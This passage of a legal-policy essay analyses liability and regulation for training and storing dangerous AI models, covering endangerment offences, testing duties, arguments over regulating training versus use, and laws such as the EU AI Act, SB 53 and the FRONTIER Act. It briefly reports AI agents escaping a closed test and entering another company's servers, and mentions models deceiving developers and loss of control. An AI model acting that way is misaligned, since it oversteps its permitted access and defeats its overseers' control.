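The closest criminal analogue for a developer that means no harm is an endangerment offence. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly endanger another person. Pennsylvania's version, the General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person*, covers reckless conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The offence doesn't require that anyone be hurt or that the offender intend harm.

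New York grades reckless endangerment by the size of the risk and the offender's attitude. Recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious injury is a misdemeanour (Public.Law, *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20*). It is a felony if the conduct creates a grave risk of death and the circumstances show "depraved indifference to human life" (New York State Senate, *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*).

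These offences are general, so a prosecutor could try to use one against an AI developer without waiting for a new law. According to commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature, the state used to deal with reckless endangering in separate statutes that all concerned danger to human life, and then followed the Code in adopting general provisions.

The attempt would probably fail in most cases. The Hawaii commentary mentions a conviction for firing a gun in a populated area, where the danger to bystanders was immediate. Stored weights are at most an indirect danger, in Duff's sense. A misdemeanour also carries a small penalty for risking mass deaths. Legislators who like this approach would do better to write a specific offence, such as recklessly training or storing a model with a dangerous capability without adequate containment or security. That offence would not cover a careful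 developer, even if its model were highly capable.

### Conscious and unjustified risk

Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless person consciously disregards a risk that is both "substantial and unjustifiable". A manager who honestly believes a model will be harmless is not reckless, however foolish the belief. A vague sense that AI may be dangerous some day would not be enough either, because the disregarded risk must come from the conduct in question.

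Whether a risk is substantial can depend on how a court measures it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a training run has a 20% chance of producing a dangerous biological capability, a thief has a 5% chance of getting the weights, and a thief who gets them has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack that kills 100,000 people. The chance of disaster is only 1 in 10,000, but the average is ten deaths per run, which few people would accept from a factory. Under the Code, courts are to consider the nature of a risk as well as its degree, so a small chance of an enormous harm can count as substantial.

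The developer's best defence is that the benefits justify the risk. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to save a patient is not reckless, and a company may say the same about training a model that speeds up medical research. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) makes a similar argument about hacking skills, which can help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them.

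This defence works well for the decision to train a general model at all. It is much weaker for particular shortcuts, because leaving the weights on a poorly guarded server does not help any patient. A court should ask whether the company had to take the risk to produce the benefit.

Companies also cite competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider whether other public models have the same capability and weaker safeguards. Other companies' recklessness does not excuse a developer's own, but the comparison is fair up to a point, because the theft of a model adds little risk if anyone can already download one that is just as dangerous. A company whose model is the first of its kind cannot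 make this argument.

### Predicting a capability before training

Developers can be at fault for failing to foresee a capability only if they had a way to foresee it. The usual tool is a scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller training runs that predicts how a larger one will perform. These formulas predict a model's average error on text fairly well, but researchers disagree about how well they predict particular skills.

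*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data from earlier studies and found that most tasks followed no predictable scaling law. Some scores rose suddenly, some fell as models grew and others showed no trend. A law that held in one experimental setting could fail in another.

Later results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted scores on twelve popular benchmarks directly from the training budget and found the predictions accurate across 130 experiments. The largest models had 17 billion weights and were trained on 350 billion pieces of text, which takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations by the usual estimate. That is nearly 300 times less than the European threshold of 10^25.

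In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its checkpoints, the versions developers save during training. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with about 3.6 for a standard formula. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

None of these benchmarks measures whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A small average error can also hide a large error on the one skill that matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar amounts of computation vary widely, because later training often brings out hidden abilities. It estimates the best performance models of a given size are likely to reach, which is more useful to a safety regulator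 than an average.

A developer can often foresee that a training run might produce a dangerous capability, but can seldom be certain that it will. Recklessness and negligence are therefore workable standards for a large training run, while knowledge would rarely be provable until somebody tests a checkpoint.

### Detecting a capability during training

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, explains that developers can't test checkpoints constantly. They instead set a safety buffer by testing for a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one, so that the model is unlikely to reach the dangerous level before the next test. The buffer may be measured in computation or in months.

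Choosing the buffer requires a prediction. In 2024 Anthropic's policy called for tests that would give warning across a sixfold increase in scale, but the company admitted that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently and that it had relied on rough estimates in one domain (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the danger was minimal at the time. In February 2026 it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like.

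Tests can also miss an ability that a model already has. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and one model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% with no change to its weights. In late 2024 Palisade Research gave models a command line, better prompts and several attempts at each problem, and the models solved 95% of a set of high-school hacking exercises. Google DeepMind researchers had earlier reported 29% on the same exercises, but part of the improvement came from newer models.

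Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, including prompting the model to reason in steps. The company judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low. A court assessing negligence would still have to ask what a careful tester would have tried at the time, and not judge the company by prompts discovered later.

### A checkpoint crosses the threshold

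Suppose the company with the general model is halfway through a large training run. Its testers ask people without biological training to plan the production of a dangerous virus, some with the latest checkpoint and some with only ordinary internet access. The group with the model does better by enough to exceed the company's threshold for biological risk. The company did not want this result, but it had forecast a one-in-five chance of it.

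The table shows whether the company would be guilty of training a model to a dangerous capability, depending on the level of fault the statute requires and what the company does. In the last column, the company never ran the test.

| Fault required | Stops, secures the weights and reports | Continues as before | Avoided testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not guilty | Guilty only if it wants the capability | Guilty only if it wants the capability |
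| Knowledge | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty if it was aware of a high probability, unless it believed otherwise |
| Recklessness | Not guilty if its earlier precautions justified the risk | Probably guilty | Guilty if it was aware of a serious, unjustified risk |
| Negligence | Not guilty if it took reasonable care before the test | Probably guilty | Guilty if skipping the test was a gross failure of care |
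| Strict liability | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty, if anyone finds out |

Strict liability is hardest on the responsible company, which tests its model and reports what it finds. That company is already guilty when it discovers a dangerous capability, and reporting it means admitting the offence. Requiring proof of purpose is too lenient, because a company can continue training with full knowledge of the danger and still say that it wanted only a better medical model.

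The company might also do only part of what it should. If it stops the run but leaves the checkpoint on an ordinary server, it could be guilty of a specific endangerment offence for careless storage. If it secures the weights, reports the result and then resumes training under close monitoring, it would violate a ban that required only knowledge of the capability, but it would probably not be reckless, because its precautions help justify the remaining risk.

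OpenAI did something close to this with Astra, although the capability was hacking rather than biology. On August 7, 2026, after several days of test results, it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" capability. It strengthened the encryption and protection of the weights and planned tests with government agencies and outside groups. It also paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, but allowed other work to continue. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model on September 3 with stronger protections against harmful hacking. A knowledge-based ban would have made the continued training a crime, even though OpenAI took the precautions legislators would presumably want.

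### A duty that begins on discovery

A statute could impose duties on a developer once it discovers the capability, and punish it for breaching any of them rather than for having produced the capability. The developer would have to secure the weights at once, suspend training until its containment was adequate for the new capability, and notify an authority confidentially within a few days.

A statute is necessary because criminal law does not generally punish people for failing to act. Under section 2.01 of the Model Penal Code, an omission is a crime only if the offence expressly covers it or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. Without such a duty, a company that fails to report a dangerous checkpoint may have committed no crime.

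This approach avoids much of the unfairness of a possession offence that begins at acquisition, because the developer knows what it has before the duty starts. But legislators must decide how sure the developer has to be. If the duty had required confirmation, OpenAI's would have begun 25 days after its first announcement about Astra and only two days before the release. The duty should begin when tests give the developer good reason to think the model may have crossed the threshold.

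Legislators must also decide whose knowledge counts. Under the Model Penal Code, a company's liability for most serious crimes depends on whether its board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct. Under a test like this, a company could delay its duty by keeping bad results from senior staff. It would be better for the duty to begin when the testing team gets the result, and to require the company to have a procedure for passing it on.

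Compliance can be expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output. It also described great cost and delays to its research. A duty triggered by discovery would impose such burdens only on developers that had found something dangerous.

### What the companies have promised

The three leading developers already have rules that resemble this duty, but a dangerous biological checkpoint would be treated differently at each.

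Google has the clearest system for early detection. Its April 2026 framework provides for assessing checkpoints when a round of later training ends, and it sets alert thresholds meant to warn before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches the critical level for biological weapons, Google recommends security designed to resist insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The framework treats further development as acceptable once that security is in place, or if Google judges its security adequate for another reason, such as that it matches what competitors have. The framework requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff.

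OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has rules for "Critical" models and also requires security controls at the lower "High" level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objected that the framework did not specify how to respond to a "Critical" model, and OpenAI had to work out much of that response when Astra reached that level. OpenAI's separate document for complying with the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight, so a stored checkpoint that could help make a virus would apparently fall outside it.

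Anthropic sets its basic threshold at significant help with making and using chemical or biological weapons for people with, say, an undergraduate science degree. It promises filters, access controls and protection of the weights at that level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy went further, with a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development where necessary if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

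Anthropic's reporting rules have a gap for biological capabilities. An internal model must appear in the company's regular risk reports if it poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research, but a biological capability alone does not trigger this requirement. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing release does not by itself stop training or protect the weights.

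Each company can rewrite its framework and decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. A legal duty would set the same minimum for competitors, which would address part of Anthropic's concern about pausing alone.

### The incentive not to look

A duty that begins only when a developer discovers a dangerous capability rewards developers for testing less, as does a possession offence that requires actual knowledge. A company that tests thoroughly may have to stop its training run, while a careless competitor continues.

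Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless she actually believes it is false. A manager who cancels a test for a dangerous capability because she is almost sure the model has it would therefore count as knowing that it does. The rule doesn't cover a manager who thinks the chance is one in five and prefers not to find out.

A separate duty to test would cover both. It could require tests before a run resumes from an earlier model, at set intervals of computation, and at the end of each round of later training. Strict liability is reasonable, at least for modest fines, because a developer always knows whether it has run a scheduled test. The prosecutor would not need to prove what anyone suspected about the model.

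The testing schedule needs some flexibility. In 2024 Anthropic finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline because staff were improving their methods. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Six months is a long time at the current pace of development, so a better rule would keep the interval short and allow brief extensions for a stated reason.

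A developer could also satisfy the schedule with weak tests. The law would have to require serious attempts to bring out a model's abilities, with suitable tools, repeated tries and versions that do not refuse dangerous requests, under strict containment. Outside testers would help, since they have less reason to want a low score. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes outside testing among his proposals for legislation, although he runs Anthropic, which would be subject to it.

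Developers will still fear that an honest report could be used against them. American aviation regulators partly address this fear by usually waiving the penalty for a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days. An AI law could likewise bar prosecutors from using a prompt report to prove that the developer was negligent before the test. The protection should not cover anything the developer does after seeing the result.

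## The competing reasons for regulating training itself

A legal duty to test, guard or report a model costs money and applies even to companies that have hurt nobody, so its supporters have to explain why the law should not wait until somebody uses the model to do harm. They give four main reasons. Acting early may prevent an irreversible loss. A company that exposes strangers to serious danger without good reason is already doing wrong. Only the developer knows what its models can do. A company that has paid for a model will be reluctant to keep it off the market.

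All four have to answer people who would regulate only what is done with AI.

### The case for regulating only use

A model that can design a virus harms nobody until someone acts on the design. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that the law has always targeted harmful uses of technology rather than its development. No single law governs how companies build computers, but anyone who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. Murder is a crime whatever the tool, and legislators have not written special rules for making hammers. Laws against fraud, discrimination and deceptive trade practices already apply to people who use AI, so Perault would put resources into enforcing them, for instance by training prosecutors.

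a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* adds that rules on development are a "weak proxy" for preventing harm. If a legislature wants less fraud, it can prosecute fraudsters, or it can ask everyone who builds a tool to assess how a fraudster might misuse it. The assessment burdens many developers whose products nobody will misuse, and a developer can complete it perfectly and still sell a product that criminals like.

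Lawyers often say that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm with the least burden. Although users cannot change a model's weights, a16z argues against putting liability on the developer by default. It says a developer could bring the risk close to zero only by refusing whole categories of requests, which would make the model far less useful to everyone else. It wants courts to presume that users are liable for what they ask a model to produce, unless the developer was clearly at fault, for example by designing the product for wrongdoing.

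Critics also worry that regulating training would concentrate power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (*Dislightenment*, 2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. It concludes that the only way to stop people from misusing a general model is to give them a tightly controlled service instead of direct access. A few organisations would then have full access, while everyone else had the service. a16z similarly argues that the cost of regulation favours large companies, which can afford audits and lawyers more easily than startups can. It invests in startups, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument is plausible.

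According to a 2024 opinion article in Fortune, legislators should depart from current rules only once they understand how much AI adds to existing risk.

This argument is a good one when the harms are ordinary. A victim of AI-assisted fraud can often identify someone to sue, and a court can order compensation. Neither is likely after a mass-casualty attack with a stolen model. The thief may work for a foreign intelligence service, and no company could compensate a hundred thousand bereaved families.

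A supporter of liability can answer that the developer should pay if it guarded the weights carelessly. The threat of a lawsuit would help, but no court can make a company pay more than it has. If a theft would do $500 billion of damage, the threat gives a company worth $10 billion a reason to spend on preventing it only as if the damage were $10 billion. Some opponents of training rules would not accept even this much liability. Willison (2024) quotes the argument that if the creators of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create them.

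Regulating use can also be a large project. Jeremie Harris of the AI security company Gladstone AI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating them one by one would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole", according to openparliament.ca. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* similarly warns that regulating use may sound more market-friendly but often covers far more.

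The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Someone who wants to regulate only deployment can accept rules on internal use, which *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) counts as a form of deployment. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* supports a national standard for model transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber risks. The camps now disagree mainly about whether the law should require anything more of developers while they train or store a model.

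The four reasons for saying yes support different duties:

| Reason | Notice | Security and testing | Permission | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Yes | Yes | If developers cannot be trusted to judge their own safeguards | Only if no safeguards are good enough |
| Culpable risk-taking | Where secrecy is part of the wrong | Yes, with penalties for carelessness | No | Only for runs that nothing could justify |
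| Information | Yes | Testing, so that there is something to report | No | No |
| Incentives | Yes, before the run | Yes, with the response to bad results fixed in advance | Possibly, before the money is spent | No |

### Prevention

Supporters of prevention argue that the state should stop serious harm before it happens, if it can. In *Preventive Justice*, Ashworth and Zedner (2014) examine measures that range from police searches to the detention of people with contagious diseases. According to Carvalho's (2015) review of the book, they trace prevention to the origins of the liberal state and its duty to protect citizens from harm. But they hold that the state also has a duty of justice, which requires it to respect individual rights, and they worry that the state usually puts prevention first when the two duties conflict.

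English civil orders show how that can happen. In Tzannetaki and Billis's *Interview with Professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner* (2020), Ashworth describes about twenty-five kinds of preventive order, most of which a court can make without a criminal trial. For instance, if the police persuade a court that someone may be a danger to children, the court can forbid him to go near playgrounds. Breaking the order without a reasonable excuse is a crime, whatever he intended, and in many cases he could in theory go to prison for five years. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* objects that such orders restrict liberty over harms that may be too vague, remote or indirect to justify a criminal offence.

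An AI regulator could gain a similar power if it wrote special conditions for one company and managers could go to prison for any breach. Legislators can reduce this danger by using fines and orders to comply to enforce such conditions, and by reserving prison for offences that apply to everyone. A duty to lock up a file also interferes with liberty much less than a duty to stay away from a swimming pool. Carvalho's main criticism of the book also applies here, which is that Ashworth and Zedner prioritize the principles that limit punishment, although people sometimes demand security for the sake of their own liberty.

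Prevention matters most when a loss can't be reversed. AI is a plausible example because, as METR points out, the weights can still be stolen after a training run is stopped. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as proof that this can happen. But Meta had already shared the weights with outside researchers, so the leak is weak evidence about weights that a company keeps to itself.

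The theft of a model could do harm even if, as a sceptic might add, anyone can download an equally capable one a year later. The thief could carry out a cyberattack within days, and defenders may need that year to repair their systems.

*Dislightenment* warns that regulation, too, can be hard to reverse. This is a serious objection to a licensing system that leaves a few companies in control of the market, since those companies would defend the system. It is a weak objection to a duty to guard weights, because a legislature could repeal that duty without much trouble.

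Even if all this is right, a duty on training is worth imposing only if it removes substantial risk that a rule on release would not.

### How much risk a release rule leaves

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a capable model and holds it for six months. Each month, there is a 1% chance that the company loses custody of the weights through theft or escape, and half of such losses lead to serious harm. If the company still has custody after six months, it releases the model. Without any rule, 10% of releases lead to serious harm. A release rule reduces this to 1%.

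The chance of keeping custody for all six months is 0.99^6, or about 94.1%, which leaves a 5.9% chance of losing it. Half of those losses cause harm, so the risk before release is 2.93%. The risk from release is 1% of 94.1%, or 0.94%. The table shows the same calculation with better security.

| Monthly chance of losing custody | Risk before release | Risk from release, with the rule | Total | Share before release |
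|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.93% | 0.94% | 3.87% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.99% | 1.29% | 23% |

Two people could therefore agree on every principle and still disagree about the law, because one thinks companies lose custody ten times as often as the other does. The two risks are equal when the monthly chance of losing custody is about 0.33%, or one in 300. There is too little public evidence on theft to say with confidence whether the leading developers are above or below that rate.

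At the 1% rate, the total risk without the release rule would be 12.3%, and the rule removes more than two-thirds of it. Theft makes up most of what remains because the rule has removed most of the other risk, so a high share for theft does not mean that the rule has failed.

Starting from the first row, better security would reduce the total more than a perfect release rule would. Cutting the monthly chance of theft to 0.1% would lower the total from 3.87% to 1.29%, while a perfect release rule would lower it to 2.93%. Sceptics who say theft is too rare to need a training rule are assuming good security, which a company might not keep paying for if it had no duty to.

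A release rule can increase the risk of theft if it makes companies delay a release. If the company in the first row held its model for twelve months, the risk of theft before release would rise from 2.93% to 5.68%. A legislature that makes companies delay a release should therefore also make them guard the weights until then.

The calculation treats every harmful event as equally bad and ignores both theft after release and the model's possible benefits to medicine or science. A ban on training would reduce every risk in the table to zero, but it would also remove those benefits, so the table cannot justify a ban. CFG wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to develop and to demand safety guarantees before development starts. Prevention supports going that far only where no practical security or containment would reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

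### Culpable risk-taking

Prevention can justify rules that cover people who endanger nobody. A driver who speeds on an empty road may be safe, but enforcing the limit for everyone reduces accidents. *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (Duff and Marshall, 2015) distinguishes between criminalising conduct because the ban would prevent harm and criminalising it because the conduct is itself harmful.

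The argument from culpable risk-taking holds that a company wrongs people by exposing them to a serious and unjustified risk, even if, by luck, no one is harmed. Few would deny this of a company that stored explosives beside a school. If a model's weights are stolen, however, the harm depends on what the thief chooses to do.

Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, reviews a book by Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch that tries to limit blame for such remote harms. Legislators can start by weighing the size and likelihood of a harm against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty. Simester and von Hirsch argue that this is not enough when the harm depends on another person's decision, because people are entitled to answer only for their own actions. A causal link to another person's later wrong does not justify blame, even if that wrong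 is quite likely. The accused must also have some "normative involvement" in it, for example by encouraging it, advising on it or supplying a product whose core function is to do harm, such as a military flamethrower. Supplying a car does not count, because cars have legitimate uses.

A model fine-tuned to design pathogens is like the flamethrower, and a general model is more like the car. *Harm and Wrongdoing in Criminalisation Theory* (von Hirsch, 2014) gives less weight to what a person intended or foresaw than to how far the conduct supports the later choice. By that standard, a company that trains a general model does not become involved in a theft merely because it knows that thieves exist, and it does nothing to endorse one.

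Without some limit like this, the law could blame people for almost anything. *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* discusses the theory that begging leads to serious crime because it suggests to criminals that nobody is policing the area. A ban on begging based on that theory punishes beggars for unintentionally influencing criminals they may never have met.

Ferzan thinks Simester and von Hirsch's limit is too narrow. She quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who denies that anyone has a moral privilege to send a jogger across Central Park at night for a pack of cigarettes. The person who sends the jogger does not endorse a mugging, but a pack of cigarettes is a poor reason to risk one. Ferzan would ask in every case whether the risk was justified, though she admits that this moves the problem without solving it.

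Ferzan's approach would let a court condemn a company for storing weights carelessly without blaming it for the thief's choice. But it gives no reason to condemn a company that guards its weights well and has good reason to train the model. Ferzan mentions a trained gun owner who lives alone, away from children. A law that restricts his gun because someone might steal it stops him from doing something justifiable because others might do wrong. Justifying such a restriction requires the argument from prevention, and therefore evidence about theft.

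METR also objects to secrecy, arguing that companies that develop powerful models and announce them only at release put the public at risk without its "knowledge or consent". People who live near a chemical plant haven't individually consented to it either, but they know it is there and can complain to an inspector or vote for stricter rules. They can't do that about a model they have never heard of. This supports telling an independent authority about the model and publishing the company's precautions, although publishing the model's capabilities could attract thieves.

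Even a real wrong may not deserve prosecution. Duff and Marshall say that a harm principle gives legislators a reason to criminalise conduct, but that drawbacks or a better alternative may outweigh that reason. They also mention a *Model Penal Code* rule under which courts must dismiss a case if the conduct did not cause or threaten the harm the law was meant to prevent. A similar rule for AI would protect an engineer who filed a security form two days late while the weights were safe.

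### Information

Sometimes the state needs to know about a model before it can decide whether to act. The developer knows how much computation it plans to use, what its tests have found and whether anyone has broken into its systems. Outsiders know only what the developer tells them, unless an employee speaks up, which is why METR wants much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

One objection is that the developer may not know much either, since tests can miss a dangerous capability. But an authority that receives test results from several companies can compare them. It may notice that one company's tests are unusually weak, and it can ask for better ones.

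The knowledge must also be useful to someone. METR gives the example of image generators that can produce photographs of events that never happened. People who know that such a model exists can be suspicious of surprising pictures that others may believe. Similarly, an early warning about a model's hacking skills would give software companies time to fix their products. A government could ignore the warning or leak it. Both risks are reasons to limit what companies must report and who may read it, but a leak would be a serious problem if the report describes exactly how to get a dangerous result from a model.

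Companies already publish a good deal voluntarily, but one reason to require publication by law is that they choose what to publish. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra within days, but in 2023 it did not tell the public or the FBI that a hacker had broken in.

A reporting duty needs a clear definition of what companies must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning products set up for some use, but not for the models inside them. A company might therefore be unsure whether the theft of an unreleased model counts. A law could avoid this doubt by listing test results above a threshold, thefts and escapes from containment as events that companies must report.

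The need for information has the widest support of the four reasons. Hyperdimensional, which agrees with much of the case against regulation, accepts reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations because there is no broad agreement about what such models will be able to do. a16z would even protect companies from having their reports of failures used against them, provided they report promptly.

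But this argument supports only a requirement to notify the authority of a training run, along with the testing and record-keeping that make the notice useful. Once the authority knows about the run, the state has the information it needed, so the argument gives it no reason to stop the run. A ban could make matters worse, because a company that trained in secret would have a strong reason to hide its results.

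### Incentives

A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model before considering whether to release it. The argument from incentives holds that this spending creates pressure to release. That pressure can exist even if the developer ignores money it can't get back, as economists will say a sensible company should.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training a model costs $300 million and releasing it would bring in $1 billion. Suppose also that the model has a danger that would probably cost the company $800 million in lawsuits and lost customers if it released the model. If the company discovers the danger before training, it expects to lose $100 million on the project and abandons it. If it discovers the danger after training, it has already spent the $300 million, and it expects to be $200 million better off releasing the model than withholding it. It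 therefore releases a model that it would not have trained had it known about the danger.

If the company expects a release rule to be enforced against dangerous models, it cannot count on the billion dollars and will be more careful about what it trains. Drug regulators do reject medicines that companies have spent heavily to develop. But refusal is harder once customers are waiting for a finished product and politicians are praising it. The company may also profit from using the model internally, which a release rule might not prevent.

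CFG's evidence for such pressure comes mostly from other industries. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. According to CFG, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside competitors' vehicles. The crash is good evidence that competition can weaken safety, but it does not show that money already spent was the cause. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models are evidence that AI companies can resist the pressure, though neither case shows what a company close to bankruptcy would do.

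Capabilities are hard to predict, so an authority that had to approve or refuse a training run beforehand would often be guessing. It would be better to require the developer to tell the authority, before the run, which test results would make it stop, tighten security or cancel a release. The developer would make these commitments while stopping would still cost it little, and would need the authority's agreement to relax them later.

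The pressure may begin earlier, when a company borrows money to build data centres and has to keep them busy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating large AI developers rather than particular models or uses, as American law already does with insurers and financial firms, whose products also change quickly. An authority could then examine a developer's security, finances and plans before any training run began.

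## Laws and bills whose duties begin at training

Laws in Europe and the United States already regulate training lightly, mainly by requiring notices, published safety plans and incident reports. A bill in Congress would also let the government stop a training run, and some newer proposals would make a developer wait for approval before continuing one.

### Notice to an authority

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The company must send the notice even if it argues that its model is an exception.

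Because developers plan large runs in advance, the deadline can come early. Suppose a company schedules 3.6 × 10^25 operations over 100 days. At a steady pace it would cross the threshold on about the 28th day. But it would know this beforehand from its plans, so the two weeks could run out before training starts.

The Act's requirements are less clear for a company that never intends to sell its model. The Act applies to companies that place models on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Read literally, it requires no notice from a company that trains a very large model and keeps it to itself. The Act's preamble narrows this gap slightly by exempting models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model used internally to help run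 a commercial service might therefore count as being on the market, but one kept in storage apparently would not.

Under the Act, duties begin at training, but only for a company with some connection to the market. A company with a systemic-risk model must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

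In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planning, whether or not the model would be put on the market. Companies also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and what safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a fairly small model of that kind might still be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

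### Duties for anyone who has started training

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. As of June 2026, SB 315 had passed the Illinois legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature.

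Starting a training run makes a company a "frontier developer" under SB 53, but that status alone brings few duties. The company must report certain incidents and publish a report on each new model when it deploys the model. Only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework.

This revenue test works partly like a deployment trigger, since companies usually earn revenue by selling something. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a leading model without ever offering it to anyone. SB 53 would not require a framework from that laboratory, however dangerous the model was.

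SB 53 covers large developers' models even if nobody outside the company has seen them. The developer's framework must address internal use and how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft, so it applies even to a model in storage. The developer must also send the state a summary of its internal-use risks, normally every three months. But SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow its own plan. It sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that honestly describes weak protection and provides it has probably complied.

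An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to protect a model against theft, make sure they could shut it down and write a safety protocol before starting to train it. These duties would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of whether they would be used in high-risk settings. This is essentially the argument for regulating use. A year later he signed SB 53, which still covers developers based on the models they train but replaces most of SB 1047's fixed requirements with disclosure.

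These laws do little about someone who fine-tunes a public model at home to design a pathogen, because the fine-tuning uses far too little computation to cross any of the thresholds.

### Reports of thefts and escapes

American definitions of a reportable incident differ on whether anyone must already have been hurt. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control of a model generally counts only if it leads to death or injury. This is a serious weakness, because the report may come too late to prevent the harm.

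The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would remove that condition. It would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control, as a "critical safety incident". The developer would have to report an incident to a Commerce Department official within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. SB 53 allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

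The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows the difference. Nobody was physically hurt, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the agents' conduct met a separate test for models that deceive their developer in a dangerous way. The House bill does not define loss of control, but agents that escape from a closed test and enter another company's servers presumably qualify. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, so the House bill would have required a report by July 23, the day its sponsors introduced it.

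The bill's list of incidents does not include dangerous test results. When OpenAI found in August that it could not rule out a "Critical" hacking capability in Astra, nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it, so the 72-hour rule would not have applied. The separate House bill from June 2026 that PYMNTS described would cover this situation by requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities.

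### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, divides developers into three tiers. The lowest includes every company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must report incidents, and must publish a report whenever they deploy a new model.

To count as "large", a developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework, whereas SB 53 does not provide for such requirements. Every three months, the developer must also send the department a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

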